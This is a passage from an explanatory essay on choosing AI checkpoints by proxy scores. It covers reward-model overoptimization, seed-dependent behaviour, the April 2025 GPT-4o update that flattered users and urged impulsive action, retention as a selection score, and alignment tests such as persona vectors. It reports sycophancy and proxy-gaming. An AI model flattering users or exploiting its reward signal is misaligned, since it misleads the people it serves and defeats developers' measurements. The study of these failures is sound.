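With 5,000 candidates, the gain formula would predict an improvement of about 1.8 standard deviations, but the actual improvement is almost zero. A team choosing among a few dozen checkpoints is unlikely to run into a quirk this rare. The risk is greater in an automated search through thousands of variants, or when training on the same score has made the quirk common.

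### The best-of-n experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the best-known demonstration of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, though they selected answers rather than models. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks the one it scores highest. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model as a "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, and could then calculate both the proxy score and the gold score of any answer.

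To compare different amounts of selection, they measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's ordinary ones, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, over the chosen answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made them. For best-of-n it has a simple formula. Let *u* be the fraction of the model's ordinary answers that a given answer beats. For a single random answer, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of log *u* is −1/*n*. The divergence is therefore

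$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With natural logarithms, this is about 0.2 for 2 answers, 2.3 for 27 and 10 for 60,000, roughly the largest number they tried. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here α reflects how useful the proxy is at first and β how quickly it stops being useful. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak is at *d* = 2, for example, the best number of answers is about 150. Choosing from more would raise the proxy score but lower the gold score, though the gain would disappear completely only at about 24 million answers. Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the decline. Reinforcement learning on the proxy followed a slightly different curve and moved the model much further from where it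 started.

In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami and colleagues (2024) later proved that the distance formula is in general an upper bound, and is exact only if two answers never tie. For example, the actual distance is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, however large n is. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues scored answers with several reward models and marked down those on which the models disagreed. This almost eliminated the decline under best-of-n in their tests, though it offers less protection against errors that all the reward models share.

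*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether raising a proxy score improves true quality depends on how common extreme errors in the score are. If very large errors are far more common than under a bell curve, the proxy score can rise without limit while the true quality ends up no better than it began, even when the KL divergence is small. If errors have thin tails and are unrelated to quality, stronger selection can keep improving the true quality.

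Picking one of 27 checkpoints applies little optimization pressure by this measure (a divergence of at most 2.3), unless training has already optimized the checkpoints for the score used to pick between them.

### Loss as a guide to capability

Validation loss can rank checkpoints wrongly when the team only wants more correct answers. Consider 100 questions with two options each. An early checkpoint gives the right option a probability of 80% on 90 questions and 30% on the other ten, so its accuracy is 90% and its average loss is 0.32. A later checkpoint gives the right option 99% on 94 questions and 0.1% on the other six. Its accuracy is 94%, but its loss is 0.42, almost all of it from the six confident mistakes, so a team choosing by loss would keep the less accurate early checkpoint.

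Apicella and colleagues measured how far the chosen checkpoint fell short of the best one, as a percentage of the best test result. They reported the 95th percentile, which only one run in twenty exceeded. For image networks trained on the usual loss, this gap was 18.3% when they chose the checkpoint by that loss and 1.8% when they chose it by accuracy. With C-Loss, which limits the penalty for any single mistake, it was 1.6%. These results fit the explanation that a few confident mistakes distort the usual loss. The gaps are probably slightly overstated, because the winner's curse inflates the best test result.

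Accuracy-like measures did worse when they also decided when to stop training. On tabular data, choosing by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, after a full run gave a 95th-percentile gap of 17.1%, against 31.2% for the loss. When training was set to stop after 20 passes without improvement, the gap was 43.4% for macro-F1 and 33.5% for the loss. A likely reason is that macro-F1, like accuracy, moves in jumps, so it can stay flat for 20 passes while the network is still improving, and training then ends too soon.

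Loss on general text is an even weaker guide when the models come from different families. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models on six difficult reasoning tests, including competition mathematics and programming, and found an average rank correlation of 0.36 between this loss and test accuracy. They then had each model predict each next token in worked solutions written by stronger models. From these predictions they calculated 80 measures, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on certain kinds of token.

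Combining these measures raised the average correlation to 0.81 on tests not used to fit the combination. If we use rank correlations in the gain formula as an approximation, picking the best of 18 models would improve quality by about 0.7 standard deviations with the loss and 1.5 with the combination. The best single measure had a correlation of only 0.54. Its correlation was 0.62 when the researchers picked it using the results of all six tests, so choosing a proxy can also produce a winner's curse.

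The same kind of measure can help early in training, when models get so few questions right that accuracy hardly distinguishes them. Patel and colleagues compared 25 collections of training text in pairs, using very small models to predict which collection in each pair would produce the better billion-parameter model. One measure predicted more than 85% of the pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's training compute. Ranking the collections by the small models' benchmark accuracy took roughly 10,000 times more compute to do as well.

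In another test, they used the first 80,000 steps of a training run to predict benchmark accuracy at step 1.4 million. Predictions from their measures were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss. But their measures gave the most accurate prediction on only five of the ten benchmarks, and the best measure varied from one use to another. Anyone adopting such a proxy still has to check it on the kind of model and task they care about.

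### Base scores and later potential

*No Second Run* tests how well benchmark scores predict results after fine-tuning, using 23 checkpoints from one pretraining run of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Each checkpoint was scored on 22 benchmarks, given a small amount of supervised fine-tuning, and scored again on 13 benchmarks suited to fine-tuned models. The 13 earlier checkpoints went through the fine-tuning data twice and the ten later ones once, so the paper ranks the two groups separately.

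The rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.796 in the earlier group and 0.438 in the later one. The later group's lower correlation may be partly due to its narrower range of scores before fine-tuning, which was 1.2 points compared with 2.7 in the earlier group. In the later group, the checkpoint that scored highest before fine-tuning reached 71.9 afterwards, which was 0.3 points above the group's average and 1.0 point below the best checkpoint's 72.9.

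The last checkpoint in each group was the best after fine-tuning. Ranking the checkpoints by how long they had trained would have worked better than ranking them by benchmark score. Calculated from the published results, the rank correlation between training length and the score after fine-tuning is 0.96 in both groups. Between steps 123,000 and 210,000, the score before fine-tuning stayed near 61 while the score afterwards rose from 65.3 to 66.8. A team watching only the score before fine-tuning might have stopped training too early. The developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints could be noise, but the overall trend is less likely to be.

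However, more training doesn't improve everything. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* describes simple tests of whether a model works out an answer or copies a superficial pattern. In one, the model sees a series of addition and subtraction problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer breaks the sequence. A 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of these final problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its loss and results on common benchmarks stayed steady throughout. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

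The researchers used these tests to pick a strong checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens and a weak one at 4.9 trillion. After mathematical post-training, the strong one did better on graduate-level science questions. After general post-training, it resisted 53% of *prefilling attacks*, in which an attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue, while the weak one resisted 21%. The strong checkpoint also beat the final pretraining checkpoint on both measures. However, further pretraining improved performance on tasks similar to the post-training data, so which checkpoint was better depended on what the developer wanted.

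This result is promising for choosing by a more relevant proxy, but it rests mainly on two checkpoints that the researchers selected as extremes. Performance on one of their tests often predicted performance on another poorly. Even for two collections of film reviews, the correlation between checkpoints' results was only 0.43. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found a similar mismatch with a different method. After fine-tuning on one set of conversations, models with longer pretraining had steadily lower loss on conversations of the same kind, but their loss on a different set levelled off or rose slightly.

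Comparing candidates after a little fine-tuning helps, but it can still miss important differences. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained six versions of a model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1% of the total. After identical fine-tuning, the six scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing requests and general capability. The same further post-training then produced very different results across the six, whether it used pairs of preferred and rejected answers or reinforcement learning. Their fine-tuned scores would have given a team almost no basis for choosing among them.

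Sometimes a higher score after fine-tuning even predicts a worse final model. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, studied a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes *g* attempts at a problem and learns from the differences between them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and earns a reward of 0 or 1, the expected variance of the rewards within the group is

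$$p(1-p)\frac{g-1}{g}.$$

When a model makes eight attempts at a problem, the expected variance of their pass/fail scores is 0.22 if its success rate *p* is 0.5, but only 0.02 if *p* is 0.02. At the lower rate, all eight attempts fail about 85% of the time, and the model has nothing to learn from. Long fine-tuning can also make a model's attempts nearly identical, which leaves few differences to learn from. In one series of coding models, checkpoints with more fine-tuning ended up worse after reinforcement learning, with the chance of solving a problem within ten attempts falling from 0.806 to 0.481. The checkpoints' single-attempt success rates before reinforcement learning were negatively correlated with their final results. In a second series, reinforcement learning narrowed the differences between checkpoints without reversing their order.

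One possible way to measure a model's potential is to change its weights slightly and see how its score changes. *Neural Thickets* (2026) defines *solution density* as the probability that a random change to the weights raises a model's score by at least a given amount. In the Qwen-2.5 family, larger models had a higher density. This comparison between models of different sizes doesn't show that a developer could use solution density to choose the better starting point from two similar checkpoints.

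### The case for one capability factor

The strongest evidence for choosing by one score comes from Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They suspected that benchmarks rank models differently largely because some models have had more training on certain tasks. To even this out, they fine-tuned 61 models on each benchmark's own training examples before testing them on it. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

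They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two benchmarks put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Without the extra training, τ averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks disagreed on average about 24% of pairs of models. After it, τ averaged 0.76, and they disagreed about 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. One question-answering benchmark that had seemed an outlier went from an average τ of 0.23 with the others to 0.74.

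After the extra training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, and for 93% within one family of models. Loss also predicted performance much better. For pretrained models without instruction tuning, loss on text before any task training predicted how well they did after it. This is compatible with the weak results for loss in the study by Patel and colleagues, who tested finished models from different families without extra training, so differences in preparation remained.

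These results support using a single score to choose a starting model when the candidates differ widely and the chosen model will be fine-tuned for a particular task. A business that can't test 61 models on its own data could fine-tune them on one suitable public benchmark, or use someone else's results, and expect the ranking to hold fairly well for its own task. The choice of capability benchmark is also less of a concern, as long as every model gets the same preparation.

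They offer less support for choosing a model that will be used without extra training. Such a model has had only the preparation its developer gave it, so the relevant level of agreement is the lower one, 0.52. Even among mathematics benchmarks, average agreement was only 0.55 before the extra training, compared with 0.84 after it.

The results also do not show that one score can separate neighbouring checkpoints. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the common factor probably reflects large differences in size and training. Suppose this factor explains 86% of the variation and everything else explains 14%. If a team then compares candidates that are a tenth as spread out on the common factor but vary as much in other ways, the factor's share falls to about 6%. This is an extreme case, because the other differences would probably shrink too, but it shows why a factor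 that explains most of the variation among 61 varied models may explain much less among ten checkpoints from one run.

All 24 benchmarks also measured capability by accuracy, and most were multiple-choice. A model's rank on such tests might predict its rank on another test with right and wrong answers. But agreement among capability benchmarks provides no evidence about whether a model flatters its users or invents sources.

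## What selection does to qualities nobody scored

A team that picks a checkpoint by its accuracy on science questions also picks, without measuring them, how much the checkpoint flatters people and how often it invents sources. If an unscored quality is uncorrelated with the score among the candidates, selection leaves it to chance. If the two are correlated, selection raises or lowers the quality on average, and this shift is called a *side effect of selection*.

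### How large the side effect is

Let *U* be an unscored quality with standard deviation $\sigma_U$ across the candidates, and let *r* be its correlation with the score. The gain formula for the target quality works for any other quality too, so with a selection strength of $m_n$ the expected side effect is

$$r \, m_n \, \sigma_U.$$

Suppose a team keeps the top scorer of 27 checkpoints, and the score has a correlation of −0.3 with how often a model admits that it doesn't know an answer. The selection strength is 2.0, so the expected shift is −0.3 × 2.0 = −0.6 standard deviations. If the checkpoints' rates of admitting ignorance have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the winner's rate is on average 3 points below the mean. If the scores and rates follow bell curves, the chance that the winner admits ignorance less often than average is about 73%.

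A correlation of this size is easy to miss. Even if the team measured the unscored quality on all 27 checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.3, the 95% interval would run from about −0.61 to 0.09.

If the score and the other quality are uncorrelated, the expected shift in that quality is zero, but the winner is as likely as any other candidate to be the worst of the 27 on it. The team also misses a chance to improve that quality. If all 27 checkpoints scored equally well, choosing among them by the other quality would improve it by 2.0 standard deviations without lowering the score.

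The effects can build up when a developer starts each release from the last winner. Suppose each new set of 27 candidates centres on the previous winner, with the same spread and the same correlation each time:

| Number of releases | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shift with a correlation of −0.3, in standard deviations | −0.6 | −1.2 | −3.0 | −6.0 |
| Chance of ending at least 2 standard deviations below the start, correlation −0.3 | 7% | 28% | 68% | 90% |
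| The same chance with no correlation | 2% | 8% | 19% | 26% |

A developer who compares each release only with the previous one would see small changes, each well within the ordinary spread among candidates. The shifts accumulate only if each release builds on the weights or training recipe of the one before. If a team trained every release from scratch with an unchanged recipe, the unscored quality would fall by 0.6 standard deviations once and then stay at that level.

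### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well on new examples of the same kind as the training data. These models may behave very differently from one another on other kinds of data.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of data that reward the wrong behaviour. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so looking for ink makes a model more accurate on their photographs. Training for accuracy on those photographs therefore pushes every model towards relying on the ink. When a task is underspecified, two identically trained models can have different flaws, because nothing in the data favours one flaw over the other.

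This can happen when forecasting an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease to *β* others per day at first and stays infectious for *D* days. Early case numbers grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so they determine only that difference. The values *β* = 1.3 and *D* = 1 fit the early data as well as *β* = 0.35 and *D* = 20, since both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. A fitting program could settle on either pair depending on where it starts its search, but the first pair predicts that at most about 3% of the population will be infectious at once, and the second predicts about 58%.

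D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing when they trained 50 neural networks to classify images, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ImageNet's standard pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which implies a gap of about 11 points between the best and worst of the 50. Accuracy on the standard pictures was at most weakly correlated with accuracy on the altered ones, and the differences on the standard pictures were about as large as chance alone would produce. A team that kept the top scorer would have gained almost nothing on standard pictures and left its accuracy on pixelated ones to chance.

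The medical examples are less clear. Ten versions of an eye-disease model varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten versions of a skin-disease model seemed to vary in their accuracy for people with different skin types, but sampling noise could easily explain this for three of the four types tested, and the result for the fourth is only suggestive.

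Underspecification also affects which people a model misjudges. Suppose two models predict whether 1,000 loan applicants will repay, and each is wrong about 100 of them. The applicants include 800 people from one group and 200 from another. One model makes 80 mistakes in the larger group and 20 in the smaller, an error rate of 10% in both. The other makes 40 and 60, so its error rates are 5% and 30%. A lender who looks only at overall accuracy can't distinguish the models, because both are 90% accurate.

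Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) define model multiplicity as the existence of equally accurate models that differ in their predictions or in how they reach them. They warn that a lender choosing by accuracy alone may end up with an arbitrarily unfair model from among those that tie. Someone refused a loan could also ask why the lender didn't use an equally accurate model that would have accepted them, and the lender couldn't answer by pointing to accuracy. Pauline Kim, a legal scholar they cite, replies that nobody is entitled to have a particular model chosen. That seems right, but it also leaves the lender free to choose the fairer model.

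Black and colleagues see this freedom as an opportunity, since a developer can often make a model fairer without making it less accurate. US law already puts some pressure on lenders to do so, because they can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group if a less harmful one would serve the business as well. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposes going further by requiring companies to make a reasonable search for such alternatives before they use a model.

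Raising accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement between models. When there are two possible answers, two models can disagree on up to 20% of cases if both are 90% accurate, and on up to 2% if both are 99% accurate. But few models of human behaviour come close to 99%, and Black and colleagues argue that the complex models which raise accuracy are often more sensitive to random choices in training, so they may disagree more. Scoring extra qualities doesn't always remove the disagreement either. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites work in which adding requirements at the selection stage still left equally good models that disagreed.

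### Language models that differ by a seed

D'Amour and colleagues also trained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, for 100 models per task. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person identified by profession, and measured how strongly each model's errors and preferences correlated with the actual share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On another task, judging whether two sentences have the same meaning, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

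On the sentence task, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its reliance on gender was 0.21. As a rough estimate from the side-effect formula, picking the most accurate of 100 models would increase reliance on gender by about 0.21 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations. But the 95% interval for the correlation ran from 0 to 0.40, so there may be no systematic effect. On the pronoun task, the correlation was only 0.08. Chance was probably a larger problem for these models than any systematic effect of choosing by accuracy.

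Later work on language models mostly supports this picture. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each size. Accuracy on most benchmarks was similar across seeds, and the only two outliers were runs in which the loss visibly spiked. Individual answers were much less consistent. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If chance agreement is 25%, as on questions with four equally popular options, two such models give different answers to more than a third of the questions. Scores on tests of gender bias also varied a lot, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect the cause is small, unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. The same could be true of some of the BERT results.

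Reward models are a more worrying case, because developers use them to train other models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and size, from five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. The largest ones for judging summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Some of those disagreements may have been between equally good answers. But the answers one reward model scored highest also got clearly lower scores from reward models with other pretraining seeds, and this gap didn't disappear in the larger models. Reinforcement learning on one reward model made the disagreement worse. A team that chose one of these reward models by accuracy would have had little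 idea which habits training on it would produce.

Safety can depend on the seed too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made models more harmful with every seed tried, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, the same data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a small Turkish model, reports that three seeds of one recipe failed an identity test 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials. In the next round, all three new seeds were better than the released model at resisting a wrong number stated by the user, but two of them did worse on the identity test. Choosing a seed by resistance alone could easily have made identity failures more common.

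These models were all small by current standards, and the problem may shrink with size. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models grew more alike again late in training, but the smallest never did. Agreement was weaker on rare words. So models could be nearly the same in everyday use but differ in unusual situations, where a safety problem is perhaps most likely to appear.

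### Selection in animal breeding

The side-effect formula comes from animal breeding, where people have selected on a few measured traits for generations. Breeders call the effect a *correlated response*. If they select on trait *X*, the expected change in trait *Y* in the next generation is

$$i \, h_X \, r_A \, \sigma_{A,Y}.$$

Here *i* is the selection strength, $r_A$ is the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits, and $\sigma_{A,Y}$ is the spread of the inherited part of *Y*. The extra factor $h_X$ is the square root of the share of variation in *X* that is inherited. It has the same effect as measurement noise in a benchmark. In the earlier ten-checkpoint example, that noise would shrink an underlying correlation of −0.3 with an unscored quality to −0.13. Noise weakens side effects as well as the intended gain, so a team that moves to a larger and more precise test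 should expect both to grow.

Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) reviewed more than a hundred publications on broiler chickens, pigs and dairy cattle in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*. Breeding had greatly increased growth and milk yield, but animals from highly productive lines appeared to have more problems with health and reproduction, including leg disorders in fast-growing chickens and lower fertility in high-yielding cows. One explanation is that an animal has limited resources, so whatever it uses for milk or growth is unavailable for anything else. They concluded that breeders had to select for more than production.

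The correlation between capability and another quality has to be measured for each quality and each set of candidates. There is no general reason to expect it to be negative, since neural networks don't have to divide food between milk and fertility as cows do. But as in breeding, changes that improve both traits may tend to get used up early because they are easy to accept, leaving mainly changes that improve one trait and worsen the other. A correlation measured among early candidates may therefore be more favorable than the correlation among later ones.

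### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version showed strong *sycophancy*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI picked this version. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI then ran an A/B test on a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety tests. One, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

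According to OpenAI's own account, the offline question sets gave generally good results, including those about behaviour, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged it and researchers at the company were working on related problems.

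Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to their sources, the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

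The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd praise. When one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

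OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, published on 2 May, lists several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

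So training probably produced most of the flattery and selection failed to remove it, though selection may also have added some. If the A/B test had five candidates, the selection strength was at most about 1.16. At that strength, a correlation of 0.5 between users' preferences and flattery would have made the winner about 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI hasn't published how sycophantic the other candidates were.

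Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version of ChatGPT restored in the rollback, a March update known as GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had publicly said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. This fits repeated selection, in which each release becomes the standard for judging the next. An A/B test of HH against GG could measure only how much more users liked HH, so it would not detect flattery common to both.

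OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to improve its offline and A/B tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try new models early in an optional "alpha" phase, and describe known limitations in future release notes. Its first statement had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between personalities.

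A sycophancy test might well have caught this update, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. But that test would not catch a problem with the next quality that nobody has thought to measure. People who talk to the model at length are probably a better safeguard against such problems, though it is hard to tell from this case how reliable they are. The testers were right about HH, but nobody has published how often they also felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine.

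### User retention as a selection score

*User retention* is the share of users who come back to a product within a certain time, such as a day or a week. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking usage was controversial inside OpenAI when it began in early 2023. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure.

There is a reasonable case for choosing by retention, because it reflects what millions of people do with their own time and can depend on qualities that no benchmark measures. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. A model that gave bad answers would presumably lose users to a competitor.

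But people can also return because a chatbot flatters them, keeps ending its answers with an invitation to continue, or has taken the place of a friend. If versions that encourage dependence also have higher retention, choosing by retention will increase dependence by the amount in the side-effect formula, even if nobody at the company wants that. Making a model more agreeable is easier than making it more useful, so agreeableness may account for much of the difference in retention between candidates.

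The evidence for such a correlation is suggestive at best. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be partly because lonely or distressed people use it more. The correlation is also across users, while the formula requires one across versions of the model.

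GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer for people in distress. Some users found it colder. In October, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The two models differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that less validation caused the disappointing usage, but it does show that the company was under pressure to choose between less validation and higher usage.

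One reply to these worries is that an A/B test applies very little selection. A decision whether to ship an update passes at most one bit of information into the product. Suppose each proposed update changes dependence by a random amount with standard deviation *s*, and this change has a correlation of 0.3 with the change in retention. If the company ships only the updates that raise retention, about half of them, dependence rises on average by

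$$0.3 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \times s \approx 0.12\,s$$

per update tested, counting rejected updates as no change. The random variation from a single test is about 0.7*s*, so the reply is right about any one update. After 100 tests, however, the average rise adds up to 12*s*, while the random changes partly cancel and leave a variation of only about 7*s*.

This calculation assumes that the company measures retention perfectly, that the correlation stays the same, and that nobody notices the change and reverses it. Real tests are noisier, which would slow the drift. But engineers choose which updates to propose. If they learn which changes tend to raise retention, they will propose more of them, and the A/B test will no longer be the main source of pressure. Training directly on user feedback, as OpenAI did for the April update, applies even stronger pressure.

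OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could help reduce flattery that people enjoy at first but tire of after a few weeks. It would do less to reduce dependence, because someone who relies on a chatbot for company may keep reporting that they are satisfied with it.

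## Choosing by an alignment test or a predicted trait

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test future models for sycophancy. A developer can go further and choose among candidate models by such a test, or by a prediction of how honest or harmful each one will be. The developer is then selecting for *alignment*. A model is aligned if it reliably does what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody has tested. An *alignment test* is a measurement meant to tell aligned models from misaligned ones. Selecting for alignment seems better than leaving it to chance, but the score is still a proxy. It is an unusual proxy because a capable model may be able to work out that it is being tested.

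### What the scores measure

Most alignment tests score behaviour. The tester gives the candidate a set of prompts, and another language model, the *judge*, decides whether each answer shows a trait such as flattery or dangerous advice. The score is the share of answers that show the trait. Researchers check the judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people or a different judge model.

A team can also predict a trait from a model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes while processing text. Chen and colleagues introduced a widely used way of doing this in 2025, called *persona vectors*. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied a version of it to pretraining checkpoints. The model first writes answers under two opposite prompts, such as one that elicits cruelty and one that elicits harmlessness. A judge scores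 each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that score too low on either. They then average the activations at one layer of the network over the remaining answers. If $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average for the cruel answers and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the average for the harmless ones, the persona vector is

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}.$$

To score a candidate, a team measures how far the candidate's activations on ordinary prompts lie in this direction. Chen and colleagues also applied the vectors to training data. If the example answers lie further in the cruel direction than the model's own answers, training on them should make the model more cruel. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors predicted the personality shifts from fine-tuning on narrow data.

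Researchers usually check a persona vector by adding it to the activations while the model writes and seeing whether a judge finds more of the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this for four traits at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Usable vectors first appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humour had little effect even at the end. Vectors from early checkpoints still worked on the fully post-trained model. This is good evidence that a persona vector can produce the trait, but weaker evidence that it can rank candidates, because two checkpoints' activations might differ along the vector for reasons that don't affect their behaviour.

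The direction also changes during training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A team that measures every checkpoint against one vector may therefore measure some of them badly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models with persona vectors, leaves open whether its results transfer between models or survive fine-tuning. Whether they survive fine-tuning matters here because release candidates often differ mainly in their fine-tuning.

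A further approach is to predict how a model will behave in one area from how it behaves in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on data that showed either unsafe advice or sycophancy in a single area, such as medicine. They varied the training settings and measured how often the trait appeared in other areas. If $p$ is the rate in the training area and $p'$ the rate in another area, they found that

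$$\Phi^{-1}(p') \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With illustrative values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, unsafe medical advice rates of 16%, 50% and 84% would predict unsafe home repair advice rates of 14%, 31% and 54%.

To check the predictions, they fitted the line to all but one model and applied it to the one left out. The median R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. The sycophancy predictions would be accurate enough for many choices, but the unsafe-advice line didn't fit every model. When they trained on extreme-sports advice and tested on medical advice, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

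The slope also depended on which layers the researchers trained. For medical and home-repair advice, it was 0.63 when they changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when they changed only the last three. Two candidates with the same rate of unsafe medical advice can therefore differ in how often they give unsafe advice on other subjects. Release candidates would also be harder to rank this way because their rates would probably all be low, whereas the researchers deliberately trained these models to misbehave to varying degrees.

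All these methods are ultimately checked against a judge's verdicts on answers to test prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that their judge agreed closely with human ratings, but the people rated the same sort of short answers. None of these studies compared a prediction with the model's behavior over months of real use.

### Rejecting models that fail, or training them to pass

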